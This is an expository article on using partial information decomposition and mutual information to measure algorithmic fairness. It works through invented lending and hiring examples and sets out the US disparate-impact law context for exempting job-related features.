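# Partial information decomposition as a measure of algorithmic fairness

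## Mutual information, fairness criteria and the four information components

Partial information decomposition, a method in information theory dating from 2010, splits the information that two variables jointly provide about a third into four parts. One part is available only from the first variable, one only from the second, one from either, and one only from both together. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people, later used the method to examine how a model's decisions depend on characteristics such as gender and race.

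Such a characteristic is called a sensitive attribute, written Z. A model uses features such as income, education and address to make a prediction Ŷ, which may be a score or a yes or no. Developers train the model to match the true label Y, a recorded outcome such as whether a borrower repaid a loan.

Deleting Z from the features usually does not keep it out of decisions, because other features carry information about Z. A feature or combination of features that carries such information is called a proxy. The usual example is the American zip code. Where people of one race live mostly in certain districts, a lender can infer something about an applicant's race from their zip code. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, call this the red-lining effect, after the old practice of drawing red lines on maps around minority neighborhoods.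 They also cite a result by Calders and Verwer. In a set of census records, about 30% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, a gap of 19 percentage points. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats each feature as separate evidence, widened the gap to 34 points in its predictions. With gender deleted from the inputs, the gap was still 28 points.

### Three fairness criteria

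Whether a dependence on Z is unfair is a further question, and the field has no single test for it. Three criteria for comparing groups dominate the literature. With 1 standing for an approval (Ŷ) or a repaid loan (Y), they are:

- Statistical parity: Pr(Ŷ=1 | Z=1) = Pr(Ŷ=1 | Z=0)
- Equalized odds: Pr(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, Z=1) = Pr(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, Z=0), for y = 0 and y = 1
- Predictive parity: Pr(Y=1 | Ŷ=ŷ, Z=1) = Pr(Y=1 | Ŷ=ŷ, Z=0), for ŷ = 0 and ŷ = 1

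Statistical parity requires equal approval rates and ignores the true label. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would therefore fail it wherever repayment rates differ between groups. Equalized odds compares only people with the same outcome, repayers with repayers and defaulters with defaulters, so the perfect predictor passes. But Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, point out that if the historical labels contain an unfair disparity, a model that reproduces them perfectly satisfies equalized odds and preserves the disparity. Predictive parity instead compares approved applicants, who must be equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to.

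An invented lender, North Bank, shows the three coming apart. It has 400 applicants, half of them men and half women.

| Group | Would repay | Approved among these | Would not repay | Approved among these | All approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 men | 150 | 135 | 50 | 5 | 140 (70%) |
| 200 women | 50 | 45 | 150 | 15 | 60 (30%) |

Statistical parity fails by 40 percentage points. Equalized odds holds exactly, since the bank approves 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in both groups. Predictive parity fails because 96% of the approved men would repay, compared with 75% of the approved women. It is normal for one criterion to hold while others fail, and no model can meet all three outside special cases.

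### The same criteria in bits

Each fairness criterion requires two variables to be independent, sometimes conditional on a third. Mutual information, conditioned on the third variable where there is one, measures how far the two are from independent.

It starts from entropy, the uncertainty in a variable:

H(Z) = −Σ Pr(Z=z) log₂ Pr(Z=z)

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. North Bank has as many male as female applicants, so someone guessing the gender of a random applicant faces exactly 1 bit of uncertainty. Now suppose the guesser learns that the bank approved the applicant. Of the 200 approved applicants 70% are men, and the entropy of a 70/30 split is 0.881 bits. Among the refused applicants the split is 30/70, with the same entropy. Either way the decision has removed 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits of uncertainty about gender. That reduction is the mutual information:

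I(Z;Ŷ) = H(Z) − H(Z|Ŷ) = Σ Pr(z,ŷ) log₂ [ Pr(z,ŷ) / (Pr(z) Pr(ŷ)) ]

The mutual information between Z and Ŷ is zero exactly when they are independent. Its maximum here is 1 bit, when the applicant's gender can be inferred with certainty from the decision.

Conditional mutual information, I(Z;Ŷ|Y), is the same calculation done separately for each value of Y, then averaged, weighted by how common each value is. Men make up 75% of North Bank's repayers and 75% of its approved repayers, so knowing that an applicant was approved doesn't help someone guess the applicant's sex if they already know the applicant would repay. The same is true for defaulters, because men make up 25% of all defaulters and 25% of approved defaulters. I(Z;Ŷ|Y) is therefore 0.

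In *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, Hamman and Dutta (2024) use these quantities to measure how far a model is from meeting each criterion. The gap from statistical parity is I(Z;Ŷ), the gap from equalized odds is I(Z;Ŷ|Y), and the gap from predictive parity is I(Z;Y|Ŷ). For North Bank, these gaps are 0.119, 0 and 0.070 bits.

### From measure to training penalty

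Mutual information is useful because it is zero only when two variables are independent, whereas a correlation coefficient can be zero even when they depend on each other nonlinearly. It also works unchanged for attributes with more than two values.

Kamishima and colleagues defined a "prejudice index" as the mutual information between the prediction and the sensitive attribute, here gender. They used it to train a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Ordinary training picks the weights that make the observed labels most probable. They added a penalty equal to the estimated mutual information multiplied by a number η, so the objective also favors weights whose predictions reveal less about gender. To reduce computation, they estimated the mutual information by averaging the model's predicted probabilities within each gender and comparing those averages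 with the overall one.

On the census data, the penalty narrowed the gender gap in predictions but reduced accuracy. Plain logistic regression was 85.1% accurate, with a gap of 18.9 percentage points between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes. At η = 15, the gap fell to 5.0 points and accuracy to 80.1%. At η = 30, the gap fell to 1.0 point and accuracy to 76.9%, scarcely better than the roughly 76% that predicting a low income for everyone would achieve, based on the shares given earlier. A penalty on I(Z;Ŷ) discourages all dependence of the predictions on gender, including any that arises because income itself depends on gender in this dataset.

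Equalized odds avoids that conflict, and *Fairness in Supervised Learning* (Ghassami, Khodadadian and Kiyavash, 2018) bases its method on conditional mutual information instead. The method compresses the features X into an auxiliary variable U, and the predictor uses only U. The compression maximizes I(U;Y), the information U keeps about the label, subject to I(Z;U|Y) ≤ C for fairness and I(X;U) ≤ D to prevent overfitting. The paper is theoretical and has no test on real data. The algorithm is guaranteed to converge only when the weight on the fairness term is small enough, from which the researchers tentatively infer that some levels of fairness may be unattainable at a given accuracy. Other researchers later built mutual information penalties that can be used for either statistical parity or equalized odds.

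What does a tenth of a bit amount to in approvals? Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, give a conversion for two groups and a yes-or-no decision. Write α for Pr(Z=0), the share of one group. Then

gap in approval rates ≤ √(I(Z;Ŷ)/2) / (2α(1−α))

The bound requires the mutual information I to be in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms; one bit is 0.693 nats. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, between the actual joint distribution of Z and Ŷ and the one they would have if they were independent. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is at most the square root of half that divergence. In a two-by-two table, each cell differs from its independent value by α(1−α)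 times the approval gap, so the total variation distance is 2α(1−α) times the gap. Dividing by 2α(1−α) gives the bound.

For North Bank, 0.119 bits is 0.082 nats, so the formula caps the gap at 40.6 points, close to the true gap of 40. The bound is looser when one group is small. If women made up a tenth of the applicants and the approval rates stayed at 70% and 30%, the mutual information would drop to 0.044 bits, a little over a third of what it was, while the cap would rise to 68 points. The gap would still be 40 points, but there is less uncertainty about gender to remove when nine in ten applicants are men. Comparing mutual information across datasets therefore requires looking at the group shares as well, since a small minority can face a large gap even when the mutual information is very low.

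*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* also applies a bound of this kind to representations, transformed versions of the data that an organization might share with others before anyone has chosen a classifier. Limiting the mutual information between the representation and the protected attribute Z limits the parity gap of every classifier that uses only the representation, because no computation on the representation can add information about Z.

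### Where the information comes from

Mutual information has no sign, so it does not identify which group does worse. Swapping the men and women in North Bank's table still gives 0.119 bits. The approval rates show which group does worse, but the source of the information is harder to recover.

A competitor, South Bank, also has 200 male and 200 female applicants, but exactly half of each group would repay. South Bank approves 70% of the men and 30% of the women regardless of whether they would repay, perhaps because its officers rely on a proxy for gender that has nothing to do with credit. Its approval rates and mutual information (0.119 bits) match North Bank's. At North Bank, however, the repayment outcomes already contain all the information that the decisions give about gender, while at South Bank they contain none of it. Many people would judge the two banks very differently, but I(Z;Ŷ)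 is the same for both.

Conditioning on repayment distinguishes the two banks, since I(Z;Ŷ|Y) is 0 for North Bank and 0.119 for South Bank. This suggests a general method of conditioning on whatever might legitimately explain the disparity and treating what remains as the problem.

The recipe fails when features carry information only in combination. Suppose Z is evenly split between 0 and 1, and N is a fair coin flip, also 0 or 1, that is independent of Z. One feature is N and the other is Z⊕N, where ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they agree. Neither feature alone carries any information about Z, but together they determine it. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, compare this to an encrypted letter and a second letter explaining how to decrypt it. Real data is rarely this clean, but Hamman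 and Dutta, in their paper on federated learning, suggest a milder version in which the separate digits of a zip code may carry no information about race while the full code carries a good deal.

An auditor who looks for proxies by checking features one at a time against Z would clear both N and Z⊕N. An auditor who conditions on N would find that the information in Z⊕N about Z rises from 0 to 1 bit, and may conclude that Z⊕N carries gender information of its own, although it carries none without N. Dutta and colleagues object to conditional measures of unfairness because conditioning does not distinguish between two kinds of dependence that an auditor may want to treat differently.

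### Four components and three equations

The decomposition is an attempt to keep those two kinds apart. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, start from a target variable and the sources that carry information about it. In fairness applications the target is the sensitive attribute Z. With two sources A and B there are four components:

I(Z;A,B) = Red(Z:A,B) + Syn(Z:A,B) + Uni(Z:A|B) + Uni(Z:B|A)

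Uni(Z:A|B) is the unique information about Z that A has and B lacks, and Uni(Z:B|A) is the reverse. Red is the redundant information, which either source gives alone. Syn is the synergistic information, which requires both. None of the four may be negative. Two further identities tie them to the familiar quantities:

I(Z;A) = Uni(Z:A|B) + Red(Z:A,B)

I(Z;A|B) = Uni(Z:A|B) + Syn(Z:A,B)

The same pair holds with A and B swapped. Conditioning on B thus removes whatever A shares with B and adds whatever A and B reveal only together. For the two banks, A is the decision and B is the repayment outcome. For the coin-flip pair, A is Z⊕N and B is N.

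| Case | Information in A about Z | The same, given B | Unique to A | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Bank | 0.119 | 0 | 0 | 0.119 | 0 |
| South Bank | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-flip pair | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Before 2010, the most common summary of a three-variable relationship was interaction information, which in one sign convention is I(Z;A) − I(Z;A|B). It is +0.119 for North Bank and −1 for the coin-flip pair, and nobody had a good explanation of what a negative amount of information might be. Williams and Beer explain it by splitting both terms into components. Subtracting the identity for I(Z;A|B) from the one for I(Z;A) cancels the unique information and leaves Red − Syn. Interaction information is therefore negative whenever synergy exceeds redundancy, and it can be zero even when both are large.

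The rows of the table were easy to fill in because each contains a zero that determines the other entries, but most cases have no such zero. We can compute I(Z;A), I(Z;B) and I(Z;A,B) from data, which gives three independent equations for the four unknown components. Conditional terms such as I(Z;A|B) follow from these three quantities by subtraction, so they add no further equations.

An example from Dutta and colleagues shows how much room this leaves. Let Z consist of three independent fair bits, Z = (Z₁, Z₂, Z₃), which one can picture as eight equally common groups. Let N be another independent fair bit, and let the sources be

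A = (Z₁, Z₂, Z₃⊕N) and B = (Z₂, N)

A reveals Z₁ and Z₂, so I(Z;A) = 2 bits. B reveals Z₂, so I(Z;B) = 1 bit. Together they reveal all of Z, since combining N with Z₃⊕N gives Z₃, so I(Z;A,B) = 3 bits. If r is the redundant information, the equations give 2 − r bits unique to A, 1 − r bits unique to B, and r bits of synergy. Every r from 0 to 1 satisfies them with no negative component. At r = 0 there is no redundancy or synergy, and at r = 1 there is one bit of each. By construction, Z₂ is in both A and B, and recovering Z₃ requires both, so r should be 1. The three mutual informations do not determine r, so another criterion is needed to fix it.

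### The missing definition

Defining any one of the four components determines the other three. Williams and Beer offered a definition of redundancy that drew objections almost immediately, and Liardi and colleagues now count at least 19 approaches, with no consensus. The fairness papers by Dutta and colleagues and by Hamman and Dutta use the definition of unique information from *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013).

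They start from the practical idea that if A has information about Z that B lacks, there should be some situation in which having A is more useful than having B. In their setup, an agent must choose an action, and her reward depends on the action and on the value of Z. She cannot see Z, but she can look at either A or B before picking the action with the highest expected reward. A has unique information about Z with respect to B if, for at least one set of actions and rewards, looking at A gives a strictly higher average reward than looking at B. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) retells this idea with Alice, who holds one variable and must be able to prove that she has information not available in the other.

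The agent never sees A and B together, so whether she does better with A depends only on how A relates to Z and how B relates to Z, not on how A and B relate to each other. Bertschinger and colleagues assume that the amount of unique information also depends only on the joint distributions of (Z,A) and (Z,B).

The definition comes almost directly out of that. Consider every joint distribution Q of the three variables that keeps the (Z,A) and (Z,B) distributions as they are in the data, while A and B may be related in any way compatible with them. By assumption the unique information is the same under all of them. Under each one, I_Q(Z;A|B) equals the unique information plus some synergy, and synergy cannot be negative. So the unique information can be no larger than the smallest of these values, and the definition sets it equal to the smallest:

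Uni(Z:A|B) = min over Q of I_Q(Z;A|B)

Taking the minimum amounts to supposing that at least one of the permitted distributions has no synergy. Bertschinger and colleagues consider this natural because synergy should depend on how all three variables are related, and its presence should not be deducible from the two pairs alone. Their unique information is therefore the largest their assumption allows, and their redundancy and synergy are the smallest. The minimization is a convex problem, so a numerical solver cannot get stuck in a false minimum, though they warn that solving it is harder in practice than in theory.

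When is the unique information zero? A theorem of David Blackwell's in statistical decision theory gives the answer. The agent never does better with A than with B exactly when someone holding only B could manufacture an imitation of A by adding random noise. Formally, there must be a table of probabilities λ(a|b), telling the imitator how often to announce a on seeing b, such that

Pr(Z=z, A=a) = Σ_b Pr(Z=z, B=b) λ(a|b)

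At North Bank, for example, someone who knew only whether each applicant would repay could approve a random 90% of repayers and a random 10% of defaulters, and these decisions would have the same relationship to gender as the bank's own. The bank's decisions therefore contain no unique information about gender relative to repayment. South Bank's decisions can't be imitated this way, because repayment there is unrelated to gender and adding noise would not change that.

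The imitation has to match A's relation to Z, but not A's value for each person. Suppose two features each indicate gender correctly for 90% of people, their errors are independent, and men and women are equally common. Each feature carries 0.531 bits about gender. Since the two have identical relations to Z, neither has any unique information, and the definition counts all 0.531 bits as redundant even though the features err on different people. An observer with both features has 0.742 bits, and the definition counts the remaining 0.211 as synergy. This synergy arises because two imperfect indicators are more informative together than either is alone, not because their combination hides a code. Positive synergy between two features therefore doesn't show that each alone carries no information about Z.

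In the three-bit example, the minimum can be found by hand. The third part of A, Z₃⊕N, is on its own a fair coin flip independent of Z, and so is N. One permitted distribution Q therefore replaces Z₃⊕N with a new coin flip independent of both Z and N. This leaves the joint distributions of (Z, A) and (Z, B) unchanged, but N can no longer be combined with the third part of A to recover Z₃. Under this Q, once B has revealed Z₂, A adds only Z₁, so I_Q(Z;A|B) = 1 bit.

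No other permitted distribution can do better. The pair distributions fix the information in A at 2 bits and the information in B at 1 bit. Both sources together must carry at least the 2 bits that A carries alone, so A always adds at least 1 bit to B. The unique information of A is therefore exactly 1 bit, and the identities give the rest:

- Uni(Z:A|B) = 1 bit, from Z₁
- Red(Z:A,B) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit, from Z₂
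- Syn(Z:A,B) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit, from Z₃
- Uni(Z:B|A) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

This is the r = 1 solution, which matches how A and B were built. This match is expected, because Bertschinger and colleagues prove that their components add up across independent parts of a system, so the three bits of Z can be analyzed one at a time. Interaction information for the same example is 2 − 2 = 0 bits, the same as if A and B had no redundant or synergistic information about Z.

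## Hiring with a job-related test

Suppose a company hires software engineers with a model that favors men. One of the model's features is a coding-test score, and men score higher on the test. If the test is a legitimate requirement of the job, how much of the model's gender disparity does it justify? Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) framed this question using partial information decomposition in *An Information-Theoretic Quantification of Discrimination with Exempt Features*, and refined their answer in the longer *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*.

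The model's inputs fall into two groups. Critical features, written Xc, are those the job requires, such as coding skill for a software engineer or the ability to lift a heavy weight for a firefighter. All other inputs are general features, written Xg. Disparity that the critical features can account for is exempt, and the rest is non-exempt.

General features such as reference letters can still make predictions more accurate, and they help when the critical feature leaves too many candidates. If 60% of applicants pass the test and the company can interview only 10%, it needs another way to choose among those who passed. Dutta and colleagues would let it use reference letters for this, but only to the extent that the letters add no disparity of their own.

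### The legal basis for an exemption

The idea comes from American employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required either a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants and employees, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. Liability for a practice's unequal effects, even without intent, is called disparate-impact liability. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is related to job performance, which is known as the business necessity defense.

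The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the three steps that a claim follows at trial:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

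The Equal Pay Act similarly permits a difference in pay between men and women if merit or seniority explains it. The conference paper by Dutta and colleagues relied on another rule, the "bona fide occupational qualification", which lets an employer openly select by sex in a few kinds of job. The journal version cites business necessity, which fits the mathematics better because it concerns requirements that are neutral on their face.

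Their measure corresponds most closely to the second step. It quantifies how much of the disparity the test can account for, assuming the test is job-related.

Federal enforcement of disparate-impact rules has weakened sharply since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of the rules, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. It also directed the Justice Department and the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to review pending cases that relied on them. The order matters a good deal for automated hiring because discriminatory intent can rarely be proved when software is used. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw, in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), notes that the EEOC's strategic plan lists hiring technology as a priority, but the order makes it hard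 for the agency to act against unintentional discrimination by that technology.

In a June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that the EEOC's approach to adverse impact is unconstitutional because it pressures employers to make decisions based on race. Since 1978 the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures have treated a procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it with evidence that it is job-related. Under the office's reading, a practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and SAT scores are presumed to be job-related. The Justice Department described the opinion as helping to implement the executive order.

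Former EEOC leaders disagree with the opinion, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They say that the Supreme Court has long treated Title VII's bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

The EEOC has since sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. In July, the EEOC (2026) also proposed to stop requiring employers to report the demographics of their workforces. That would remove one source of data on Z, and none of the quantities discussed here can be calculated without such data.

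These steps do not change Title VII or bind private employers, but the law firm Hinckley Allen says in *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* that they have real implications for those employers. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Civil Rights Act's standard for any screening device, whether it measures what the job requires, applies equally to software that scores résumés.

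### Three hiring models

Dutta and colleagues test candidate measures on small invented cases where most people would agree about what is fair. In the first three cases, Z is gender (1 for men, 0 for women), U₁ is an applicant's coding ability, and U₂ is general knowledge. Z, U₁ and U₂ are independent fair coin flips, so men and women are equally able. The plus signs mean ordinary addition.

| Model | Coding test (critical) | General feature | Model's score Ŷ |
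|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z + U₁ | Aptitude test: U₂ | Z + U₁ + U₂ |
| 2 | U₁ | Aptitude test: Z + U₂ | Z + U₁ + U₂ |
| 3 | Z + U₁ | Review of code samples: U₁ | U₁ |

In Model 1, men get an extra point on the coding test. The researchers suggest that such a gap could reflect a historical lack of opportunities for women, or a sample with too few female applicants. The model adds the coding score to an unbiased aptitude score. All of the model's disparity passes through the coding test, so the researchers want a measure of non-exempt disparity to be zero.

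In Model 2, the extra point is on the aptitude test, which the job does not require, so the measure should be positive. In Model 3, the coding test is biased again, but the company has also reviewed samples of each applicant's code and obtained a score that isolates ability. The model uses only that score. Gender has no influence on the result, so the measure should be zero.

In the first two models, women score 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and men score 1, 2 or 3 with the same probabilities. Only women score 0 and only men score 3, so gender is certain at those scores. The remaining three quarters of applicants score 1 or 2, and at each of these scores one gender is twice as likely as the other. The entropy of a one-third to two-thirds split is 0.918 bits, so the average uncertainty about gender after seeing the score is 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits. The mutual information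 I(Z;Ŷ) is therefore 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits.

| Model | I(Z;Ŷ) | I(Z;Ŷ given Xc) | Unique to Ŷ | Redundant | Synergistic | Desired non-exempt disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.311 | 0 | Zero |
| 2 | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.189 | Positive |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Zero |

Plain mutual information, I(Z;Ŷ), is the same for Models 1 and 2 because both compute Z + U₁ + U₂ and so give every applicant the same score. The models differ only in which test the extra point came from, which I(Z;Ŷ) does not measure.

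Equalized odds does no better if the company's past decisions used the same sum, because both models then match the historical labels perfectly and so satisfy the criterion.

### Conditioning on the test

A natural remedy is to compare men and women who have the same coding score. This criterion is called conditional statistical parity:

Pr(Ŷ=ŷ | Xc=x, Z=1) = Pr(Ŷ=ŷ | Xc=x, Z=0), for every ŷ and x

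It holds exactly when I(Z;Ŷ|Xc) is zero, and it separates the first two models correctly. In Model 1, a man and a woman with the same coding score differ only in U₂, which is unrelated to gender, while in Model 2 they still differ by the man's extra point on the aptitude test.

The criterion can also improve a model during training. In a simulation for the conference paper, Dutta and colleagues trained a classifier to decide who should see an advertisement for an editing job that required English proficiency. Z indicated whether a person was a native speaker. The three features were scores for online writing samples (the critical feature), browsing history, and living nearby. Native speakers averaged one point more on both writing and browsing. Past decisions had weighted the three features equally.

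The researchers trained the classifier without a penalty, then with a penalty on I(Z;Ŷ), and then with one on I(Z;Ŷ|Xc), estimating both quantities from correlations. These are the results at the stronger of the two penalty settings they report, with the weights scaled relative to the decision threshold:

| Penalty | Weight on writing | Weight on browsing | Weight on proximity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
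| None | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 98.5% |
| I(Z;Ŷ) | 1.01 | 1.03 | 13.9 | 70.2% |
| I(Z;Ŷ given Xc) | 2.05 | 0.02 | 2.57 | 80.8% |

With the plain penalty, the classifier chose people mostly by where they lived. Writing and browsing history carry equal amounts of information about Z, so the penalty did not distinguish between them, even though only writing mattered for the job. The conditional penalty nearly eliminated the weight on browsing history but left a substantial weight on writing. Some loss of accuracy was to be expected, because accuracy was measured against past decisions that had rewarded browsing history.

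Conditioning on the test score fails for Model 3. Half of all applicants score 1 on the coding test. They are either women who can code or men who cannot but received the extra point. The model uses ability, so its decision is 1 for the women and 0 for the men. Among these applicants, the decision reveals gender completely, which is 1 bit of information. The other applicants score 0 or 2, and the test score already determines their gender, so the decision adds 0 bits. The average over all applicants is 0.5 bits.

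The test was wrong about both men and women, and Model 3 gives them identical chances. An auditor who relied on conditional statistical parity would still conclude that the model favors women over men with the same qualifications. Justifiable fairness, a stricter criterion, requires independence given the critical features and given every larger set of features that contains them. It gives the same false alarm because the critical features alone are one of the sets it checks.

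The numbers are the same if the company has no code samples and the model instead takes gender as an input, subtracting the extra point from men's coding scores. Dutta and colleagues also treat this model as fair, because the two influences of gender cancel and leave no disparity in their sense. It might still be illegal in the United States, where Title VII has forbidden employers since 1991 to adjust employment test scores by race or sex.

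### Unique information as the measure

Dutta and colleagues get the answers they want for these three cases from Uni(Z:Ŷ|Xc), the information about gender that is in the decision but not in the coding test. By the two identities for the components, this unique information is part of both I(Z;Ŷ) and I(Z;Ŷ|Xc), so it is zero whenever either of them is zero. It is therefore zero for Model 1, where I(Z;Ŷ|Xc) is zero, and for Model 3, where I(Z;Ŷ) is zero.

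In Model 2 the coding test is independent of gender. It therefore shares no information about Z with the decision, so redundancy must be zero and all 0.311 bits are unique. The 0.189 bits of synergy arise because someone who knows the coding score U₁ can subtract it from the total. This leaves Z + U₂, which is a better guide to gender because it contains less noise.

Unique information has two other advantages over conditioning. It is always zero if gender has no causal influence on a decision, so it never gives a false alarm like the one in Model 3. Adding a critical feature also never increases it, as one would expect when an employer may use another feature to justify its decisions. Conditional mutual information can increase, as it does in Model 3, where it rises from zero with no critical features to 0.5 bits when the coding test is declared critical.

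The researchers call unique information a conservative estimate of non-exempt disparity because it avoids false alarms. They acknowledge that it misses masked disparity, in which gender influences decisions without showing up in I(Z;Ŷ). When disparity does show up there, they treat the unique part as non-exempt and the redundant part as exempt.

### A test that excuses decisions it played no part in

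That last interpretation can be wrong. The following counterexample is derived here from the definition of unique information, not taken from the papers by Dutta and colleagues.

A company has 800 male and 800 female applicants. Its coding test is strongly biased. 90% of the men pass and 10% of the women do, so the test result Xc is gender Z flipped with probability 0.1. The company's model ignores the test and hires based on a general feature unrelated to the job, perhaps a hobby listed on the résumé. This feature is Z flipped with probability 0.2, and its errors are independent of the test's. The model therefore hires 80% of the men and 20% of the women, whatever their test results.

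A second company has the same applicants and test. Its model uses only the test result, which it reverses for one in eight applicants, chosen at random.

| Applicants | Number | Hired by the hobby model | Hired by the noisy-test model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who passed | 720 | 576 (80%) | 630 (87.5%) |
| Women who passed | 80 | 16 (20%) | 70 (87.5%) |
| Men who failed | 80 | 64 (80%) | 10 (12.5%) |
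| Women who failed | 720 | 144 (20%) | 90 (12.5%) |
| All men | 800 | 640 (80%) | 640 (80%) |
| All women | 800 | 160 (20%) | 160 (20%) |

If the coding test is critical, the second company's disparity is exempt, since it comes entirely from the test. The first company's disparity owes nothing to the test, and a woman who passed has a quarter of the chance of a man who passed. Yet the unique information is zero in both cases:

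| Model | I(Z;Ŷ) | I(Z;Ŷ given Xc) | Unique to Ŷ | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby | 0.278 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.278 | 0.105 |
| Noisy test | 0.278 | 0 | 0 | 0.278 | 0 |

This follows from Bertschinger and colleagues' starting assumption that unique information depends only on how each source separately relates to the target. Here the sources are the decision and the test, and the target is gender. Both companies use the same test and hire 80% of men and 20% of women, so the joint distribution of gender and decision is the same at both, as is that of gender and test. The decision's unique information about gender must therefore also be the same. It is zero in the noisy-test model, where the decision adds nothing once the test result is known, so it must be zero in the hobby model too.

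The imitation theorem leads to the same conclusion. Someone who has only the test results can reverse one in eight of them to produce decisions that relate to gender exactly as the hobby model's do. The second company does this. Its error rate as an indicator of gender is 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 7/8 = 0.2, the same as the hobby's.

Another formula would not help if it kept the assumption about pairs and gave zero to decisions made from the test alone. The agent in Bertschinger and colleagues' setup would never do better with these hiring decisions than with the test results. But the employer's excuse depends on how the model made its decisions, which this comparison does not show.

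The error also means that an employer could reduce its measured non-exempt disparity by giving applicants a more biased test and ignoring the results. With the hobby model unchanged, all 0.278 bits are non-exempt if the test it ignores is unrelated to gender. The non-exempt part drops to 0.159 bits if the test result matches gender for 70% of applicants, and to zero if it matches for 80% or more.

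Conditional mutual information does distinguish the two companies (0.105 bits for one, zero for the other), because it compares men and women with the same test result. The reverse happened in Model 3, where conditional mutual information falsely indicated unfairness and unique information did not. Synergy alone cannot separate fair models from unfair ones either, since it is positive for both the hobby model and Model 3, which is fair.

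Zero unique information shows only that the test could account for the disparity. To find out whether it did, an auditor needs more than the joint distribution of gender, test result and decision. With access to the model, the auditor could change an applicant's test result, keep everything else the same and see whether the decision changes. The hobby model's decision would never change, so the test cannot have caused any of the gap. The causal measure that Dutta and colleagues define for when the causal model is known is also positive for the hobby model.

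### Who decides which features are critical

All of these calculations require a list of critical features, which no calculation produces. Dutta and colleagues assume the list is known. They agree that "we still need a human person applying human judgements", and recommend that fairness researchers work with lawyers and social scientists to decide which features are critical for a given application.

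The choice of which features count as critical can change the result completely. In Model 2, the aptitude test was a general feature and the non-exempt disparity was 0.311 bits. Treating the test as critical instead reduces the disparity to zero, although the model and every applicant's score stay the same. This is close to the current legal dispute. Duke Power lost in 1971 because its intelligence test was not sufficiently related to the work, whereas the Office of Legal Counsel would now presume that an aptitude test is job-related. If an employer could count every input as critical, unique information would be zero for any model, because a prediction computed from the features cannot contain information about gender that the features lack.

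Even an agreed list leaves out the third step of a Title VII claim, the search for a less harmful alternative. In Model 1, a man who cannot code gets the same score of 1 on the coding test as a woman who can, and the measure counts all of the resulting disparity as justified. Suppose this company could also have reviewed code samples, as the company in Model 3 did, and the reviews would have identified good engineers at least as well. A rejected applicant could use that against the company in court. The unique information would still be zero, because it compares the decisions only with the test the company chose.

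## Job advertisements that hide a dependence on gender

A company wants to advertise a software engineering job. It shows the advertisement to men who score above a threshold on a coding test, and to women who score below it. Dutta and colleagues use this invented campaign to show that each person's result can depend on gender while the results as a whole carry no information about gender. Suppose the company chooses among 400 people:

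| Group | Number | See the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring men | 100 | 100 |
| Low-scoring men | 100 | 0 |
| High-scoring women | 100 | 0 |
| Low-scoring women | 100 | 100 |

All of the skilled men see the advertisement and none of the skilled women do. Statistical parity still holds because half the men and half the women see it overall, so the mutual information between gender and seeing the advertisement, I(Z;Ŷ), is 0 bits. Unique information is part of I(Z;Ŷ), so it is also zero.

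Let Z be 1 for men, U be 1 for people above the threshold, and Ŷ be 0 for people who see the advertisement. Then Ŷ = Z⊕U, because the company shows the advertisement exactly when Z and U are equal. Coding skill replaces the coin flip N from the earlier example, Z⊕N.

Equalized odds would reveal the campaign's dependence on gender if the true label recorded skill, but not if it recorded whom the company chose in earlier campaigns of the same kind.

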